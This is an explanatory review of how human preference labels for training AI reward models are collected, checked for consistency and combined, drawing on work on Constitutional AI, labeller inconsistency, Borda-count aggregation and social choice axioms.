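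Coyne finds a minor case of incompatible roles in the screening test, because testing people's ability to spot sensitive speech looks like a search for independent evidence. This is only partly right, because the researchers scored the flagging test by comparing candidates' answers with their own, which fits extension. The question about which cultural groups a candidate could judge for fits the evidence role better, but Coyne's own exception might cover it, since the researchers wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. There is still a real conflict, because a candidate who noticed an insult that the researchers had missed would have lost marks for disagreeing with them.

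Coyne's other charge is that InstructGPT's labellers were told only to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and couldn't know whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. That wording comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, so it didn't shape the labels that trained the reward model. The same instructions also define the three words and rank them. In a voluntary survey, all 19 contractors who responded agreed that the instructions made their task clear. The survey doesn't fully answer Coyne, who suggests that labellers might be confused without being able to say so. After a page of the designers' definitions, labellers were also asked for their own preference, in a tie-breaking question about which answer they would rather receive.

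He classifies Anthropic's scheme as evidence, because Bai and colleagues selected people for the quality of their conversations and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Consistent with this reading, the largest reward model agreed with Anthropic's researchers slightly more than the labellers did, as we would expect if pooling labels cancelled out some individual errors.

It is less clear what the labels were evidence *of*. If each labeller decides what "harmful" means, two people can give different labels and both be right by their own definitions. The labels could be evidence about what people in general consider harmful, but then Coyne's criteria would require a representative sample, and a small group of prolific US workers isn't one. He also criticises Anthropic for running a Slack channel in which researchers discussed hard cases with labellers, which would dilute the labellers'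 independent judgement. But Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to make sure pay was fair and to hear about problems, and the chat room for edge cases was run by OpenAI, not Anthropic.

Anthropic's balancing of its two datasets is a stronger example of mixed roles. Labellers decided for themselves what was helpful and what was harmful, but the researchers decided how much each should count, and changed the balance when the policy became too evasive. This needn't be a mistake, but it means that the labellers had no say in how much help to give up to avoid harm, the most contested judgement in the scheme. Coyne warns that developers can appear to hand responsibility to labellers while keeping most of the control. Bai and colleagues are fairly open about this. They write that private companies make such decisions opaquely, and suggest that an independent organisation could create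 the data instead.

Coyne recommends a separate labelling scheme for each quality. Designers could decide on tone, ask knowledgeable people about factual accuracy, survey the community about offensiveness, and let a representative group decide whether a chatbot should take sides in political controversies. Anthropic's experience suggests that separating the qualities is the easier part, because somebody still has to decide how to weigh them against each other. Coyne accepts this, but replies that any single score already contains such a weighting. He suggests asking whether designers, evidence or a body with authority should settle the weights, which only repeats the original question of whose judgement should count.

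### Labels from written principles

Developers can also have a language model do the labelling. Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model picks whichever of two replies fits the principles better. Its choices serve as preference labels. Anthropic kept human labels for helpfulness and used the model's labels for harmlessness, so red-teamers no longer had to pick the worse reply.

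In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), researchers gave a judge model short instructions. The model had to consider whether a reply was offensive or discriminatory, whether it aided a dangerous or illegal act, and whether it gave consequential advice "without modesty or care", then use its "overall judgement" to answer yes or no. For another dataset, they asked the judge to predict which of two answers Reddit readers would upvote. The upvote question is, in Coyne's terms, a request for evidence about a community, but the harm question doesn't specify whose idea of harm the judge should use.

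The harm prompt makes one judgement explicit, that helping with crime counts against a reply, so the robbery plan would presumably fail. But suppose a user who claims to be a novelist asks for a convincing bank robbery scene. The judge model has to decide whether a realistic scene "aids" an illegal act, how much detail is too much, and whether to accept that claim. No written instruction covers these decisions, so they depend on what the model learned in its own training. Developers could add a rule about fiction, but they would then have to define fiction.

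*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) defends written principles because developers and the public can read and debate them, whereas crowdworkers' choices are opaque. This is a fair criticism of Anthropic's 2022 labels, for which each person used their own definition of harm. The advantage over InstructGPT's scheme is smaller, because OpenAI's researchers had also written detailed definitions and priorities. In both schemes, whoever applies the text has to judge what it leaves open. A company can ask a contractor or a model to explain a choice, but the explanation may not give the real cause.

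Coyne sees Constitutional AI as a mixture of roles. The designers extend their own judgement by choosing the principles, and the model supplies evidence about what the words mean, drawn from the text it learned from. That evidence might reflect community standards, moral reasoning or some blend of the two, and developers can't easily tell which. This matters most for broad principles, which leave more of the decisions to the model. *C3AI* (2025) describes earlier work by Kundu and colleagues, who found that a few general principles about what is good for humanity were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, while specific principles gave finer control over its behaviour. Specific principles also put more of the decisions in writing, where people can argue about them.

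Companies now publish much longer documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised during 2025, ranks instructions by their source, so that users can't override the company's basic rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, generally puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. It sets a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise relies mostly on the model's judgement. Both companies have therefore written down how to rank priorities, which Anthropic's 2022 labellers never had to consider and OpenAI's contractors did differently in training and evaluation. Whoever applies these documents must still judge whether a particular user who claims to be a novelist is telling the truth.

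Publishing a document doesn't give the public a say in it. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) tried to do so by letting members of the public propose and vote on principles for a language model. The researchers selected statements based on the votes, grouped and rewrote them by hand as principles, and trained a model on them. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles.

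Coyne thinks the public in such a process may have authority as well as provide evidence. This is complicated by the rewriting, because four of the researchers turned the public's statements into the final text, and two of those four also led the training or managed the project. If people vote for "The AI should not help criminals", the researchers have to decide whether the principle should mention intent or make an exception for fiction. They may do this carefully and faithfully, but the voters didn't approve the wording that the model received. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* raises the separate concern that principles chosen by most participants would govern everyone, a form of majority rule.

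Even a well-chosen principle may have less effect than the people who wrote it expect. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that researchers had not yet studied how closely a trained model follows any specific principle in its constitution. To find out how a rule against helping criminals works in practice, outsiders would need to read the rule and also test the trained model on requests like the novelist's.

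## Repeated ratings in two datasets: whether labels record stable preferences

A 75% split in the labels can also arise when half of the labels come from people who are certain of A and the other half from people who have no view and pick at random. A would then get $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ of the labels, and the reward model would learn the same gap of 1.10 as it would if one labeller wavered or people lastingly disagreed.

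Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that labels often record no real preference. They reanalysed two existing datasets to show why developers should check for this before deciding how to combine labels.

For PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, people talked to language models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. Some of them scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harm, from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about trafficking children). People were asked to use their own values for ratings between these examples. Li and colleagues chose mostly borderline prompts and didn't repeat any. Their labellers rated requests rather than answers, so the ratings are more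 useful for building a filter on requests than for training a typical reward model.

### Four kinds of answer

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people answered the same political questions months apart, often seemingly at random. Researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. People may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "don't know" as an option can change a survey's results a lot.

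A *constructed preference* is a judgement that someone forms when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another and still put a higher value on the one they rejected. People also react differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate. Such answers partly reflect what a person cares about, but they may change when the question is reworded.

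A *measurement artefact* comes from a fault in the task or from a labeller misreading it. A *genuine preference* stays much the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and predicts what the person does. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, interpret constructed preferences cautiously, repair tasks that produce artefacts, and train on genuine preferences.

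### What the repeated ratings show

The researchers counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if one person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms. The prompt, reply and model were identical in 44 of the PRISM pairs, and they sorted these cases into their four categories.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
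|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that someone who leads an insurrection isn't a good person | 63, 85 |

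The three scores for the greeting don't look like considered judgements. But the 44 cases don't show how common such scores are, because the researchers selected cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points and don't report how many identical pairs got similar scores. Three scores from one person also make three pairs, so a few people could account for many of the cases.

The classification depends heavily on the judgement of Ghafouri and colleagues. They asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each exchange, and decided that nobody could have one about a greeting. They therefore classified all 18 cases of generic content as non-attitudes. They treat this link between content and category as support for their taxonomy, but they had used the content to assign the categories.

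The larger counts have other problems. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies, and people may have good reasons to score different replies differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM labeller was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with 136 out of 683, or 20%. In their appendix, they count about 44,000 similar pairs at the same similarity cutoff, 55% of them inconsistent, so the two figures may come from different sets of pairs.

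The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers considered the prompts in three pairs equivalent. In the other four pairs, which supplied 392 of the observations, they thought one prompt deserved a higher harm rating. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations came from people who rated that prompt over 15 points higher than the other, as the researchers thought they should.

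The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of observations. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In a follow-up survey of 15 people, the average ratings within each of two equivalent pairs differed by a mean of 17.7 points, though only one of the two differences was statistically significant.

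But the prompts were similar, not identical, and a single researcher decided which ones were equivalent. In one of the three pairs, both prompts are about finding weaknesses in software, but the first asks how a security researcher would do it "without exploiting them", while the second asks for "detailed steps". A careful labeller might consider the second riskier. Elsewhere, the researchers themselves counted a stated safe purpose as a reason for a lower harm rating.

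### Removing the less consistent half

The most striking claim by Ghafouri and colleagues is that removing inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so they measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme such as self-harm or privacy:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random groups of that person's ratings}}$$

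Suppose two people rate five prompts about children's safety, ranging from an innocent question to a request for help with grooming. The first gives 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95, which has a variance of 14. The second gives 5, 20, 60, 90 and 100, which has a variance of 1,400. If random groups of five ratings have an average variance of 900 for both people, dividing by 900 gives inconsistency scores of 0.02 and 1.6. The second person looks far less consistent, even if they would give the same five ratings next week.

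The less consistent half of the labellers gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points lower on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a bias towards permissiveness. The difference may instead result from how inconsistency is measured. A labeller who considers every prompt in a theme dangerous gets a high average and a low inconsistency score. Distinguishing mild requests from serious ones lowers the average and raises the inconsistency score.

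The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the appendix. The researchers repeatedly sampled five labellers per prompt and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they sampled only from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they sampled only from the less consistent half. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but only the first 17 changes come from removing the less consistent labellers. They don't report how many verdicts would change between two random halves, though some presumably would, because so many of the prompts are borderline.

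Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered ratings. They say it remains an open question whether filtering would improve one.

### Carelessness and better noise models

A simpler explanation for inconsistent ratings is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and rate clear cases consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content. But they give no figures for the attention checks, and variation with content doesn't rule out carelessness, since people may well pay less attention to a greeting than to a question about slavery.

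Ghafouri and colleagues also address the objection that statisticians already have models in which some labellers or items are noisier than others. They accept that such models could fit the data, but argue that the categories need different treatment. They think developers can reasonably train on someone picking A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference, but can't learn anything from the label if the person has no view.

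Random labels do less damage than systematic errors. Suppose 90% of people with a view prefer A, and 30% of all labels are random. A's share is then $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$, and the Bradley-Terry gap falls from 2.20 to 1.27. A still ranks first, and a model that accounts for the 30% could recover the original gap. But a wording that pushes most people in the same direction can reverse the order, and a model that assumes random errors would count the effect as a preference.

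Developers can't learn the 30% from single labels, because a smaller majority with no random labels would produce the same share. Richer noise models therefore need repeated items too. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5% of items in a job of 10,000 labels would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. They recommend at least 20 other items between repeats, so that people don't answer from memory.

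A labeller can pass this test and still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look consistent even if the designers meant something else. The people who mistook the robot's hovering hand for a grasp could also have passed if they made the same mistake each time.

### Ratings against rankings

PRISM and PluriHarms collected ratings, but most reward models learn from comparisons, and the two methods can rank the same answers differently. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had some Mechanical Turk workers rate answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and others choose between the same answers in pairs. They converted the ratings into rankings for 500 pairs, and these rankings differed from the direct choices for 59% of the pairs.

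Most of these disagreements involved a tie under one method but not the other. The methods gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, because different workers did the two tasks. But Bansal and colleagues also gave both tasks to the language model GPT-3.5, and the winners were opposite in 8.9% of pairs. So the form of the question seems to matter even when the same rater does both tasks.

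They then trained reward models on GPT-3.5's ratings or rankings, used each reward model to choose the best of 64 answers, and had people compare the chosen answers with another language model's. The table shows how much each reward model raised the win rate over picking one of the 64 answers at random.

| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on rankings |
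|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | up 5.3 points | up 11.2 points |
| By rating them | up 5.0 points | up 4.3 points |

A developer who evaluated by comparison would conclude that rankings worked about twice as well, while one who evaluated by rating would see little difference. Neither reward model was trained on human labels, so the table shows how the form of the question affects people's evaluations, but not how it affects training on their labels.

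It isn't clear why ratings and comparisons differ. Bansal and colleagues say in their abstract that people rated denser answers higher but cared more about accuracy when comparing. An example later in the paper shows the opposite pattern for density: people preferred the denser answer when comparing and marked it down when rating. When Bansal and colleagues had raters score both answers side by side, the resulting order disagreed with the order from separate ratings on 58% of pairs. Seeing the alternative may therefore matter, as well as whether people give a score or a choice. They would have had to collect the separate ratings twice to know how much of the 58% is noise.

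### Whether a labeller's state changes the label

A labeller's answers might also depend on their state while working. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that labellers under sustained stress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. If many labellers work under the same conditions, their labels could shift together, and checks of agreement between them wouldn't reveal the shift.

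In their model, a fraction $f$ of labels come from people under strain, and strain raises the probability of choosing the validating answer by $\delta$, so the overall probability rises from $p_0$ to $p_0 + f\delta$. With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the reward gap is about 0.12. Training at $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of the validating answer by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3, so a policy that started at 50% would give that answer about 77% of the time. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

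These inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data on labellers or models. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material. Their most direct prediction is that the preference for validation grows with exposure to such material. Testing it requires records that only companies and their contractors have.

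The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tülu 3 on 200 prompts to check whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. It wouldn't test whether labellers' stress causes that style. GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for the model's newly generated answers, so human stress could have at most an indirect effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also propose a controlled comparison of labels from stressed and unstressed people, subject to ethical review, which would be more informative.

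### Why exclusion is a normative choice

Excluding inconsistent labellers is sometimes routine data cleaning, as when it removes someone who clicks at random. But in PluriHarms it would also make the verdicts stricter, because the excluded labellers gave lower harm ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a check on the labellers' age, sex or politics might show no problem even if the range of opinion about harm had narrowed.

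A developer may reasonably want stricter verdicts, on the grounds that helping with a dangerous request is worse than refusing an innocent one. That argument depends on how bad each kind of error is, and the inconsistency of the excluded labellers doesn't support it. Choosing the cutoff involves a similar judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues note that a strict cutoff discards some valid answers, a lenient one keeps more noise, and the right balance depends on which error is worse in the application.

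The case for excluding labellers who contradict themselves also depends on their role. If labels are evidence about a fact, inconsistency is a good reason to give a labeller's answers less weight. It is a weaker reason if labellers are supposed to have authority, since elections count the votes of people who might vote differently next week.

People may also be inconsistent because a question is difficult. When a frightened patient asks about their chances, a labeller torn between a candid answer and a comforting one might choose differently on different days. If developers exclude all inconsistent labellers, the labels will come from people who find the question easy. Developers could instead record half a vote for each answer, as Christiano and colleagues did when people rated two clips equally good, so that the reward model learns that the choice is close.

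## Labellers who disagree: how one score combines them

Labellers who never contradict themselves can still disagree with each other, and a reward model has to turn their conflicting labels into one score per answer. Developers seldom choose a rule for combining the labels. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the standard training loss implicitly applies a voting rule called Borda count to rank the answers.

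### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a label but isn't in the reward model's input. The labeller's identity is usually hidden, because developers pool labels anonymously. The criterion the labeller applied and information only the labeller had can also be hidden.

Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model receives the question and the answer but not the student's income, so it learns that mentioning the grant makes an answer worse. The chatbot becomes slightly more useful to most students and much less useful to those who need the grant.

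Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of labels that favour answer $a$ over answer $b$, with ties counting as half. The Borda count of $a$ is its average win rate against an answer $b$ drawn at random from those offered for comparison:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[p(a,b)\big]$$

The theorem is that one answer's fitted score is higher than another's exactly when its Borda count is higher. It assumes that labels are unlimited, that every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give each answer any score independently of the others. Some sets of labels have no finite best fit, so Siththaranjan and colleagues allow for a penalty on large scores.

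Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a shorter proof for cases with a finite best fit. It allows some answers to come up more often than others, provided that developers draw the two answers in a pair independently. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

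$$\mathbb{E}_{b}\big[\sigma(r(a) - r(b))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{b}\big[p(a,b)\big] = \text{BC}(a)$$

So each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one. The predicted rate is $f(r(a))$, where $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_b[\sigma(t - r(b))]$. Because $f$ is the same for every answer and always increases with $t$, a higher score means a higher Borda count, and vice versa.

The fit has to match only these averages. It can still be wrong about individual pairs.

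### A majority winner that comes second

Suppose labellers compare three answers to a prompt. A is blunt, B is tactful, and C is a rambling version of B. Of the labellers, 55% rank them A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of labels that each answer wins, and the fitted scores with A's set to zero.

| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total | Fitted score |
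|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A beats each rival 55 to 45, but B has the highest total and therefore the highest score. Under the fitted scores, only 37% of labellers would choose A over B, although 55% did. If developers then train a policy with $\beta = 0.5$ that starts out giving A and B equally often, it will end up giving B almost three times as often as A.

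If C is removed and the labellers' views of A and B stay the same, A's total is 0.55 and B's is 0.45. A therefore leads, and the same training produces A about one and a half times as often as B.

The winner therefore depends on which outputs developers compare and how often each appears. If A and B are equally common in the sample, B takes the lead once C makes up more than 10% of it. The answers usually come from the policy that developers are about to train, so a policy that often rambles would raise the tactful answer's score.

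Halpern and colleagues describe a related problem. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and adding another can change the scores of unrelated answers. They report a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues, who give less weight to answers that are similar to many others. Developers who use it have to decide how to measure similarity.

B may be a reasonable winner, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% of labellers rank A last. Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support, and the usual criticism is that this rewards blandness. Which kind of support should count for more is a value judgement.

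Reducing the labels on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting can reverse the result, even though it looks like data cleaning. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems do this. The scores then follow a different voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many majority votes they win. A wins two, B wins one and C wins none, so A comes first.

### When some people care more

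In the Pell Grant example, the minority has much more at stake. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 10 from B and nothing from A. If everyone picks the answer that benefits them more, 60% of the labels favour A, so A gets the higher score even though the average benefit is 0.6 from A and 4.0 from B.

More labels wouldn't reveal this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average benefits from such comparisons. Their proof compares two populations choosing between answers A and B. In the first, half the people gain 3 from B relative to A and the other half lose 1. In the second, half gain 1 and the other half lose 3. Labels split evenly in both populations, so any method must rank the answers the same way in both, even though B is better on average in the first and worse in the second.

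Borda count does agree with average benefit under some conditions, for example, roughly, when hidden context shifts the value of every answer by independent random amounts from the same distribution. Ordinary noise in people's judgements might meet this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because income matters a lot for answers about the grant and very little for most others.

Averaging benefits assumes that one unit means the same for everyone. A person's choices can show that they care more about one difference than another, but not how their gains compare with someone else's. If the minority's units are worth a tenth as much as the majority's, B's average falls to 0.4 and A wins. Asking people to rate their benefit from 0 to 10 doesn't avoid the problem, since two people may use the scale differently.

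Averaging also treats one person's gain as making up for another's loss. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits ranks the first answer higher.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average benefit a method can lose in the worst case. They assume that everyone's benefits $u$ lie between 0 and 1, which already puts people on a common scale. Each person chooses $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma(\eta[u(a) - u(b)])$, where a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average that the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. If each person gives only one label, every method has a distortion of at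 least

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

With $\eta = 5$, a person chooses an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 99.3% of the time, and the minimum distortion is 2.53. So for some population, even the best method achieves only about 40% of the possible average benefit.

Standard RLHF does worse. Without a limit on how far the policy can move, its distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, which is twice the minimum. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with $\eta$, and it has no bound in terms of $\eta$ if the two answers in a pair aren't chosen independently. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much benefit a typical chatbot loses.

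### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on Anthropic's 2022 labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The hidden context is whether a label was for helpfulness or harmlessness, when developers combine the two sets without recording this. The researchers proposed *distributional preference learning*, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores.

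One version gives each answer a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ is the chance that a random draw from $a$'s distribution exceeds one from $b$'s:

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. In both versions, a wide distribution suggests that something outside the input affects how people judge the answer. Developers can inspect that answer, or score it cautiously by using a score from the low end of its distribution.

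The researchers tested the reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one. One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The last column in the table shows how often each reward model agreed with people about which reply to an ordinary request was more helpful.

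| Reward model | Labels | Scored the harmful reply higher | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean score | Mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, cautious score | Mixed | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, mean score | Mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
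| Ten scores, cautious score | Mixed | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the level that an answer's score falls below only 1% of the time. With ten possible scores, using the cautious score meant that the harmful reply scored higher in 25 pairs rather than 47, but agreement on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The mean scores did worse than the standard reward model on jailbreaks, so the improvement came from using the cautious score.

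The method also detected the mixture. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated what share of the variation in scores came from differences between answers rather than from the spread within each answer's distribution. In the version that used normal distributions, the share was 0.89 for helpfulness labels, 0.77 for harmlessness labels and 0.53 for mixed labels. In the version with ten scores, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

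However, the researchers had to strengthen the hidden context before the test. With the original labels, the reward models could predict from the prompt which criterion applied, because most of the harmlessness labels came from red-teaming. The researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original labeller, its labels matched the human ones 63% of the time. The experiment shows that the method can find a conflict that researchers built into the data. It tested reward models on fixed replies, not a policy trained against them.

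Cautious scoring also favours some people over others, because it gives the most weight to whoever likes an answer least. That suits the stop-sign request. But suppose 20% of students value information about the Pell Grant at 10, compared with leaving it out, and the rest value it at −1. Its average value is 1.2, but its cautious score would be −1 if the model learned the distribution perfectly. The chatbot would leave the grant out, as it does with an ordinary reward model.

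### Choosing a voting rule deliberately

Social choice theory is the study of how groups can combine their members' preferences. Conitzer and colleagues argue for applying it to human feedback in their position paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Social choice researchers often start from axioms, which are conditions that any acceptable voting rule should meet, and check which rules meet them.

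Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examined two:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every labeller prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can represent that ranking, the scores follow it.

Borda count meets the first axiom but not the second. In the example with the blunt answer, the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, but the fitted scores put B first.

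Ge and colleagues showed that reward models can violate even the first axiom when they can't score every answer independently. They studied linear reward models, which score an answer by adding up its features with fixed weights. A linear model fitted with Bradley-Terry, or with any of a broad class of similar losses, can give the lower score to the answer that everyone prefers.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the failure with an example that needs only one labeller, who values an answer at half its first feature plus all of its second. Three answers have features $(1, 0)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(-0.01, 0.01)$. The labeller values them at 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and so prefers the third to the second. Two of the three comparisons involve the first answer and depend almost entirely on the first feature. If the total size of the weights is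 limited, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature. The third answer then scores about −0.01, below the second answer's score of 0.

With one labeller, preventing this failure requires an explicit limit on the weights. When labellers disagree, the loss limits the weights in a similar way, because large weights increase the loss on every label the model gets wrong.

Hollender and Kraiczy found that the failure can still occur with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with suitably bounded weights. They also showed that linear reward models satisfy the first axiom if the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the differences between answers are equally large. The second axiom can fail even under these assumptions.

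These results show that failures can happen, but they don't measure how often. Large groups of labellers are rarely unanimous, but Hollender and Kraiczy also apply the axiom to written principles, treating each one as a voter. A failure then means that an answer can score lower than another despite being more helpful and less toxic. The linear analysis also holds features fixed, while real reward models usually adjust them during training.

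Ge and colleagues designed a rule that meets both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top, in order of how many majority votes each answer wins, and skips any answer that a linear score couldn't place there without breaking unanimity. The rule assumes that a linear score can represent each labeller's own ranking. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) drop that assumption by allowing a separate correction to each answer's score. These corrections aren't available for new answers, so developers would use only the linear part, which can still break the axioms. On a dataset that records who gave each label, the linear part had 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary linear Bradley-Terry model. Nasipuri and colleagues also report an error in Ge and colleagues' proof, but say it can be corrected and the result still holds.

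Another method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, does without scores. It looks for a policy whose answers are preferred at least half the time to those of any other policy. Gölz and colleagues showed that it achieves the minimum distortion when $\eta$ is large. In the first example, the policy would always give A if nothing limited how far it could move, whether or not C was an option. Where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy gives each of the three some of the time.

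But a rule that follows the majority isn't fair in every sense. Nash learning and majority consistency both select A in the second example, even though the minority has ten times as much to gain. Axioms make the choice of rule easier to argue about, but somebody still has to decide which axioms matter.

### Separate scores for groups or individuals

Developers can also record who gave each label and fit a separate reward model for each group or person. A student from a low-income family could then get answers that mention the Pell Grant while other students don't. Each answer mainly affects the person who asked, so satisfying one group's preferences doesn't have to mean overriding another's.

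One comparison per labeller can't distinguish indifference from strong disagreement. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per labeller are enough to identify the mix of preferences, under certain assumptions about how those preferences are structured. They add that the time a labeller takes to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

Many answers affect people other than the person asking. A personal reward model for someone planning a bank robbery would presumably favour a workable plan. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study decisions where one system has to act for everybody, such as who should receive a donated kidney. Developers who fit separate scores still have to combine them. One proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, prioritises the group that does worst.

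That rule may not do what its supporters expect. In the second example, a policy that gives A with probability $q$ is worth $q$ to the majority and $10(1-q)$ to the minority. The lower of these two values is highest at $q = 10/11$, where both are about 0.91. The rule therefore selects a policy that gives A ten times out of eleven, because the minority gains so much from B that getting it one time in eleven is enough to match the majority.

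Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise a weighted sum of benefits while limiting the harm to any person or group. They justify the weighted sum with a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Under the theorem, a group's preferences must take the form of a weighted sum if they obey the usual rules for choice under uncertainty and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get.

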